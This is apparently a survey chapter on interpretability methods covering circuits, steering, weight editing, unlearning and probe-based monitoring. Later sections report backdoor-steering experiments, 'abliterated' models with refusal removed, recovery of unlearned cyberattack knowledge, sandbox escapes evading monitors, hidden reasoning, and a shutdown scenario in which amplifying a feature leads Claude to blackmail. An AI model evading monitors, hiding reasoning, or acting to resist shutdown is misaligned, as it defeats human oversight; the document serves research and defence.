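Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, but they can search for different circuits that explain the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 chooses "Mary" over "John", using a search that penalised any overlap with a circuit it had already found. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit got every test sentence right with all other connections set to zero.

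Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single mechanism for the task, but one of their own results complicates this. When they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, although it still contained all but 96 of the second circuit's connections. If the second circuit were an independent route, we might expect it to have kept working. The search may partly have built circuits that work in isolation, instead of finding routes the model normally uses.

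In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about this task. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published methods, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and which layers mattered most. Two statements chosen at random from these circuits differed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late ones.

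The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Differences in size partly explain the low overlap, because a circuit with 10 connections can't overlap by more than 5% with one that has 200. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain information about the model, but two auditors could still easily contradict each other.

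Different circuits can also be versions of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in the open Pythia family, changing only how common the tokens were in a copying task. The circuits had different connections, but the connections found for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to switch between two rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

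This is compatible with Mahale, who varied the method as well as the prompts and found almost no agreement beyond chance in how the circuits behaved. Overlap between circuits is a poor guide either way. A better test is to run each circuit on the other's inputs.

Groups of neurons have the same problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), Yavuz tested models on questions such as one about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar". Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that four neurons were enough in one model. Across three small models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

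### Recognising the same algorithm in two models

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to establish whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. They then check whether the model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If p is the share of comparisons in which the variant is more similar, the score is

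1 − |2p − 1|

If two models use the same algorithm, p should be about 0.5 and the score should be near 1. If each model always resembles its own variants more than the other model's, p is 1 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks they programmed with six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Different algorithms based on sorting averaged 0.43 with each other, but 0.01 with algorithms based on counting. On the "Mary" task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies of the models' circuits.

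If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model in place of a large one that uses the same algorithm. But they need a circuit to know which parts they can safely change, so a mistake about the circuit could carry over into the comparison. Researchers also can't tell from a high score which of several proposed algorithms the two models share.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

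In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 false positives.

Researchers can check an interpretability method by also applying it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with BERT, an older language model, in which linear probes tried to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none beat probes on 100 randomised copies of the network by a statistically significant margin. Random layers still pass on information about which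 words are in a review, and a probe can learn to use it.

Other findings held up in this comparison. Probes predicted each word's grammatical category better from BERT's middle layers than from the randomised networks. In a small Pythia model, the word embeddings alone predicted about 45% of the variation in the locations of places. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better. This is reasonable evidence that those layers learned something about geography during training.

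Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing features from random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of the same models. In many cases, automated descriptions predicted which tokens activated the features about as accurately for random networks as for trained ones, especially in larger models. Accuracy fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the random networks seem to have been preserving patterns in the text. The accuracy scores did not reflect that features from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

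*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which some parts were kept random, or close to it, using real language models. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, while the fully trained ones scored 0.90. For making targeted changes to a model, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. One partly random version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves some room for learning. But the paper also tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic of two settings, one of the four designs found 43% of the features, and the other three found only 7–9%, although the reconstructions from those three captured 71% of the variation.

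Interventions don't always prevent false positives. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, other researchers have used causal abstraction, which relies on interventions, to match algorithms to random networks.

Researchers can also misinterpret a trained network if they use the wrong control. In another experiment by Yavuz, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the original 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals also had almost no effect. These neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that the model needed whatever the question was. The comparison with random neurons alone would have seemed to show that they held information about the answer.

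### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as an estimate from limited data. Researchers would first state which questions it should answer, such as what happens when each attention head is removed. They would also state what kinds of explanation they allow, such as circuits, and how they measure errors. The best explanation e is the one with the lowest average error over the questions q:

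L(e) = E_q[D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

Here D measures the difference between the two answers. Researchers would report how uncertain the estimate is, and if several explanations tie, they would report all of them.

They would also test the result against a stated alternative, such as "a network with random weights would do just as well". To do this, they apply the same method to B randomised networks and count the number, k, that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

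p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 random networks, p is just below 0.05 if none does as well.

The choice of alternative determines what is tested. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made a difference, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block did. A low p-value is evidence only against the alternative tested, so it doesn't show that the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, though the proposal would make that choice visible.

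### How self-repair hides what a part does

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant. Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the model's raw score for the right word, but the score falls by only 0.2 when a researcher removes the head. Other parts of the network have made up the remaining 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this self-repair as the change in the final score minus the change in the head's direct contribution:

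−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Judged by ablation alone, this head would look no more important than one that contributes 0.2 and has no backup.

GPT-2's backup heads for the "Mary" task are an example of self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the score of the model's preferred word, and some MLPs that normally lower that score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

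Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads from several families of models on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They estimate that perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the operation that rescales the residual stream before the output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head causes the rescaling to increase the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed what it does.

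Researchers can detect self-repair by measuring a part's direct contribution as well as the effect of removing it. They can also hold the later parts at their original values when they remove the part. These measurements still don't settle which part is responsible for the behaviour, since one part normally produces it and another would produce it if the first were missing.

### Which published circuits pass formal tests?

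Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for circuits into three strict statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
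- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added at random.

The tests covered six circuits. Two were in transformers that researchers had built from known programs, and these fitted the requirements well. Two others came from small experimental transformers. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, while the circuit for predicting variable names in Python documentation passed only minimality.

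The two circuits from GPT-2 passed none of the tests. One is the circuit for choosing "Mary", and the other completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Removing about 20% of the first circuit's connections or 50% of the second's had little effect on faithfulness. Still, both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they do contain connections that matter for these tasks.

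Failing minimality is a fairly mild fault, because it means a circuit includes more than it needs. Passing equivalence or independence is weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes if the data don't show a clear violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss a violation.

Faithfulness scores can be unreliable even for comparing two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes pairs of circuits of the same size in which the one with the better score reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well.

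### What better experiments can fix

Better experiments can remove many of the false positives. Researchers can correct for the number of tests, repeat the analysis on randomised networks, and replace activations with those from similar questions. Most of this takes little compute, and some controls need only one extra run of the model. Researchers can also report how much their conclusions change with other reasonable settings, which would expose the kind of disagreement that Mahale found.

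Ties between explanations are harder to break. Two interventions were enough for the network with neurons A and B, but GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations of heads to ablate. Some backup routes may also work only on certain prompts. Researchers can rule out the rival explanations they think of, and each new kind of intervention can rule out more, but researchers usually can't show that no rivals are left.

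Sometimes two explanations make the same prediction for every permitted intervention, so no number of experiments using those interventions could distinguish between them. Researchers would then have to allow other interventions, add an assumption such as a preference for simplicity, or report both explanations.

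## Can models be steered cheaply and reliably through their internals?

Engineers can sometimes change a model's behaviour without knowing which of several explanations of the model is right. They need a method that makes the intended change, works on new inputs, has few side effects and preserves the model's other abilities. An engineer who makes a customer-service model more polite, for example, doesn't want it to start getting refunds wrong. People can already change models with prompts and fine-tuning, so a method that acts on the internals should do better than these with the same resources.

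Steering avoids the extra tokens that a prompt adds to every request and the training run that fine-tuning requires, but finding a good vector, layer and strength can take hundreds of trial responses. The results also need careful checking. Turner and colleagues judged their wedding vector by the share of completions that mentioned weddings, so a model that brought up weddings in every answer would get a perfect score.

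### The mathematics of steering

Researchers usually compute a steering vector as a difference in means. They record activations at one layer for texts that contain a concept and for texts that don't, then subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

To steer, they add a multiple of v to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

To remove the concept instead, they divide v by its length to get a direction u of length 1, and subtract whatever the activation contains along u:

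h′ = h − (h · u)u

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per token. Two wedding texts give activations of (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two other texts give (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference v is (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The product h · u measures how much "wedding" an activation h contains. It is 6.4 for the average of the wedding texts and 1.4 for the average of the other two.

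A new prompt has the activation (2, 1), with a wedding content of 2. Adding v once gives (5, 5), with a content of 7, slightly above the average for wedding texts. Removing the direction gives (0.8, −0.6), with a content of 0. That is lower than in ordinary texts on other subjects, so removal can cause side effects too. Researchers can reduce this risk by setting the content to 1.4 instead.

The vector (0.8, −0.6) is everything in the activation apart from the wedding content, such as what the user asked. Its length is 1, and adding v doesn't change it. But the model rescales the residual stream before each layer, so the layers respond to proportions. This vector's length is 45% of the activation's before steering, 14% when α is 1, and 2% when α is 10, which makes the activation (32, 41). At that point, later layers receive very little signal from the question and about eight times as much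 "wedding" as real wedding texts produce. A model steered this hard tends to repeat itself or write nonsense.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers often fix a feature's coefficient at a chosen value c, which they call clamping. They leave the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged, so the result is

h′ = h + (c − a)f

where a is the feature's original coefficient and f is its direction. Clamping therefore adds less of the direction where the feature is already active.

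### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used two layers from each model and 500 concepts per layer, taken from automated labels for SAE features. For each concept, the methods that needed training data could use 144 example answers, half of which contained the concept. These examples cost less than a cent per concept.

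In the steering test, each model had to work a concept into its answers to ten everyday instructions. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one using five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

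so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and an answer with a zero for anything gets 0.

A second test measured detection, using passages with and without each concept. Some of the passages without it used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages over the four layers were:

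| Method | What it does | Steering (0–2) | Detection (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes the instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for both tests | 0.543 | 0.938 |
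| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, by label | Uses the feature with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, by data | Uses the feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | Finds the main direction of differences between random pairs | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | Finds the direction along which texts with the concept vary most | 0.105 | 0.652 |
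| Linear probe | Trains a classifier and steers along its direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make texts with the concept more likely | 0.026 | 0.912 |

The score for full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. For detection, Wu and colleagues also tried counting words, which scored 0.914, so the passages were fairly easy to tell apart. Two gradient-based methods did worse than guessing.

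Prompting's lead in steering came mainly from the larger model, where it scored 1.07 at both layers, compared with about 0.7 on the smaller one. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, scored 0.633 at one layer of the smaller model, not far behind prompting's 0.698, but only 0.630 and 0.401 at the two layers tested in the larger model. Steering through internals may therefore fall further behind prompting as models get better at following instructions, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

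Difference in means beat SAEs on both tests, but less decisively than the average scores suggest. It won about 59% of the concept-by-concept steering comparisons, counting ties as half. With every method, models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased.

The linear probe was among the worst methods for steering, although it was among the best for detection. One reason may be that a probe only has to separate texts with the concept from texts without it, so it can use parts of the activation that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the concept raises only the first, while random noise raises or lowers both together. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, which gives the direction (1, −1). Steering with this direction would also lower the second number, which the concept doesn't affect.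 The difference between the mean activations of the two sets of texts would give a direction close to (1, 0).

### Attempts to revise the ranking

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the SAEs' poor steering on their labels, which often describe single words instead of broader concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", discarded features that had little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, SAEs came close to LoRA on AxBench's scoring but remained below prompting.

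This shows that AxBench underestimated what the best SAE features can do. But the method keeps only concepts that match a feature well, so the result doesn't show that SAEs can steer towards any concept an engineer chooses. The method also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 responses to choose the strength for each feature.

AxBench's lowest score, for the supervised steering vector, may also be misleading, because how well a vector steers can depend heavily on how researchers train it. Hewitt cites later studies in which vectors trained by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains the models, steered better than differences in means and damaged the quality of the text less.

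Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train models to follow instructions. That would be a good objection if the aim were to compare how well the methods locate concepts, but an engineer who wants a model to talk about baseball has no reason to care why prompting works better. Steering is more useful where instructions are unreliable, such as when a user can override them or when an auditor wants to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. AxBench doesn't cover these cases.

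### Differences between concepts and inputs

Steering vectors can work well for some concepts and not at all for others. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a measure called linear accessibility to predict which concepts a vector can control. The measure reflects how directly the model's output step could read a concept from the activations. In five models, it correlated with the largest effect of steering at between 0.86 and 0.91. More accessible concepts also tended to give a larger effect for the same amount of collateral damage.

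Some concepts were present in the activations but could not be steered. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a non-linear probe detected all five families of factual concepts that the researchers tried, but their linear accessibility was zero and steering had no effect. Checking accessibility first could save engineers a lot of searching. They could do this on a smaller model, since measurements on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights predicted the effects on Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.85.

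The effect of steering also depends on the format of the text used to build the vector. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) built vectors for the same tasks from open questions in English, open questions in French and multiple-choice questions. Each test prompt gave three examples of one task, two examples of translating English into French, and then a query. Models usually continued translating, and the researchers tried to steer them back to the first task. They compared function vectors, which combine the attention heads with the greatest effect on a task, with concept vectors, which combine the heads that represent the concept most consistently across formats. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but those effects varied less when the vector came from a different format.

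Using more examples to compute a steering vector helps only up to a point. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a vector computed from 150 pairs of examples usually pointed within about 18 degrees of one computed from 500 pairs. The direction is fairly stable by then, but it can still steer the model poorly.

Steering failed on a safety problem in *Ghost Hunt*, where Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They tested 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models worked no better than steering in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone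 worried about a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so studies that rely on these tests may underestimate the side effects.

The refusal direction is an exception to this pattern, at least in popularity. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the refusal direction so that the model agrees to almost anything. Some have millions of downloads. People can evidently make this change to many models with little effort, but we can't tell from its popularity what else it changes.

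### Which features will steer behaviour

Researchers usually choose a feature for steering by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that looked almost identical by these criteria. Both were active on the word "green" when the model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

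The researchers could tell the two features apart by the later features each one connects to. They ranked these connections using both their strength in the weights and how often the features were active together. The feature that changed the answer led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second feature led to features for writing colours as codes, such as 00FF00, which suggested that it should matter when a prompt asks for a colour code. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

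To test whether the approach works more widely, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely each was to have an effect. A score of 0 means the right feature always ranked first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated the features most, 0.446 when also given the words they promoted, and 0.355 when given the later connections as well. The connections helped, but a score of 0.355 still puts the right feature at an average position of about 2.4 in a group of five, so an engineer would have to test several features.

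The researchers applied the same idea to features related to desperation. In a fictional scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 is given information that someone plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. It was also the only one that led the model to blackmail when amplified.

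### Neurons for steering, detection and auditing

All these methods start by computing or training a direction, but every neuron in an MLP already adds a fixed direction to the residual stream. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether these neuron directions could replace the trained ones in open models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the texts that activated them, automated descriptions, and the words the J-lens linked to their outputs. Neither method used training or labelled examples.

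The neurons steered about as well as trained methods. This is a lower standard than matching prompting, which beat almost all trained steering methods on AxBench. The neurons also generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could be useful for detecting a new kind of harm that nobody has collected examples of.

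Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons help an auditor find out what fine-tuning has done to a model. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the numbers. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 58 models with hidden behaviours, such as a false belief or a secret word the model would hint at but never say. It audited each model three times with each of three sets of tools:

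- With only the model's outputs, it identified the behaviour in 40% of audits.
- When it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, it succeeded in 61%.
- With information about the neurons as well, it succeeded in 75%.

One of the models talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor still found it all three times when given information about the neurons. Shone and Dunlap's explanation is that fine-tuning reuses neurons whose roles pretraining has already set, so an auditor can infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from changes in those neurons.

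These are some of the best practical results from acting on a model's internals, and steering alone accounts for more than half the improvement. Most of the models were public, and ten clean ones served as controls. But Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using descriptions of how each model had been trained, which an auditor of a real system wouldn't have.

### Editing stored facts

Steering changes activations while the model runs, but researchers can also edit the weights, usually to change a fact the model recalls. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They asked GPT-2 XL questions such as where the Space Needle is, and added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name so that the model could no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one place at a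 time. Restoring MLP activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, was most effective at recovering the answer.

ROME edits the second matrix, W, of one such MLP:

W′ = W + dcᵀ

If the neurons' activations are a, the edited MLP outputs W′a = Wa + (c · a)d. The edit therefore adds a steering vector d whose strength depends on the input. ROME computes d to produce the new answer, such as "Paris", and computes c so that c · a is 1 for the Space Needle and as small as possible for other text. If c · a were 0.2 for another landmark in Seattle, the edit would add d at a fifth of the strength it has for the Space Needle.

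In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared, fact by fact, where restoring activations had the most effect with where editing worked best, and found almost no relationship. Some layers were better to edit than others, whatever the fact. This casts doubt on using the experiment that located the fact to explain why the edit worked. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer, since the edit might override information from elsewhere.

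An edit can also change too little. If an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should then place it in France. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues found that editing methods often failed to make these related changes, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

More recent work on neurons helps show why facts are hard to edit. In 15 of 18 cases, according to 新智元, making a model lose a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When Shone and Dunlap removed the fact of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered with Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez, and gave no indication that the fact was missing. The news report adds that missing facts may cause some of the similar false answers that unedited models give. For an engineer,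 a confident wrong answer could be a worse side effect than no answer.

Edits that change a general habit may be easier than edits to single facts. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics by rewriting some of its MLP weights without any training. Qwen often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to compute a direction. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to steering along this direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations. Astra's texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's own answers. ZhiW also improved the edit by training the part that sets the strength.

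### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning methods train a model to lose a category of knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Developers often judge these methods by how badly the model then does on multiple-choice questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained this way and concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

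Some of the models scored close to 25% on a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions with four options each, about what guessing would achieve. 新智元 reports that Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities the models gave to the text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter. But by this measure, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. In a few of the models, restoring the original behaviour of several dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough to put some suppressed answers back in first place.

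The methods hid the knowledge in different ways. Those that did best on the usual test seemed to work like a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as a trigger that disrupted the model's computation. Others let the model compute an answer but blocked it in the last layers by greatly amplifying neurons that are active on all text. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, pushed the activations in one shared direction on cybersecurity questions. When the researchers removed only that direction, the right answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

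Other evidence supports this. 新智元 describes a 2024 experiment in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly lost. Accuracy on other facts that the models couldn't have deduced from these returned to 88% of its original level. In December 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* reported that researchers had recovered supposedly lost facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

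Hiding an answer still stops people who only type questions, but it offers much less protection when anyone can download the weights, since an attacker could undo the change with a small edit.

### Is successful steering evidence of understanding?

Steering can show that a direction causes a behaviour, but this is weak evidence about how the model normally produces it. ROME, for example, could change a fact at layers that had little to do with recalling it. Hewitt's four-task vector shows that an effect at one strength isn't enough to establish that a direction represents the concept it is named after. Researchers should also check that random directions of the same length don't have the same effect, a test that the backdoor experiments failed.

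The evidence is better when an explanation predicts a result that people would not otherwise expect. For example, the researchers used the connections of the two "green" features to predict which question each would affect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a larger example, from a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two possible answers. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when an added sentence suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer. The researchers traced the drop to features that detected harm, which interacted with a refusal feature to stop certain attention heads from attending to the right answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

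This supports their explanation, but a vaguer one, that the feature makes the model less helpful by some unknown route, would also account for the recovery. The researchers could distinguish between the two by suppressing the feature only where it feeds into those attention heads. If accuracy recovered just as much, they would have good evidence for the route as well as the feature.

A failure to steer is just as hard to interpret. Gemma-2-2B's activations contained the factual concepts, but adding their directions had no effect. The model may use this information in a form that no single added direction can reproduce, or other parts of the model may compensate for the change.

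## Can reading a model's internals reveal what it does not say?

A monitor only has to read a model's activations and raise an alarm, not change the model's behaviour, so it can use information that researchers can't use to steer the model. Such monitors already detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as accurately as language models that read the text, and they cost far less to run. The evidence that they could detect a model deliberately deceiving its developers is much weaker, because researchers have almost no confirmed examples to test them on.

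### Why written reasoning is no longer enough

Language models usually work through hard problems in writing before they answer, and developers use this reasoning to oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one advanced model reads another's reasoning and actions and tries to stop anything harmful. This works best when the monitored model can't do difficult tasks without writing out its reasoning.

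Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

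In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of this model's runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

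In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on these tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. The developers have seen similar changes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that reads its text has less evidence to use, even if the model isn't hiding anything. Lindsey therefore considers white-box monitoring more urgent now.

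### How a probe becomes a monitor

Most white-box monitors are probes. To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts and give each one a label y, such as 1 for a request to help with a cyberattack and 0 for a harmless request. They run the model on every text and save the activations h from one layer, often near the middle. The probe converts an activation into a probability that the text is harmful:

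p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a learned direction, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If a text is harmful, the probe's loss is 0.11 when it assigns a probability of 0.9 to "harmful" and 4.6 when it assigns 0.01. Training the probe does not change the model's weights.

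Researchers then use other labelled texts to choose the threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but causes more false alarms. The model already computes its activations, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation.

A prompt has an activation for every token, so researchers also need a way to combine the scores. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. Suppose each harmful token scores 5 before the function σ, and every other token scores −1. A prompt of 20 tokens, half of them harmful, averages 2. A document of 1,000 tokens with the same 10 harmful tokens averages −0.94. A monitor that uses the highest score instead gets 5 in both cases, but any one of the 1,000 tokens can then cause a false alarm.

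Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met this problem when they built probes for Google's models. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. One of their solutions was to average the scores within every run of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe had learned to treat as important, and take the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token while still letting a harmful passage stand out.

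### Probes for harmful requests

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The tests included long documents, known jailbreaks and attacks written by software, none of which were in the training data. The researchers scored each method by combining missed attacks and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

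The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro reading the prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two in a cascade worked better still. A cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining cases to a language model. One cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. But the probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

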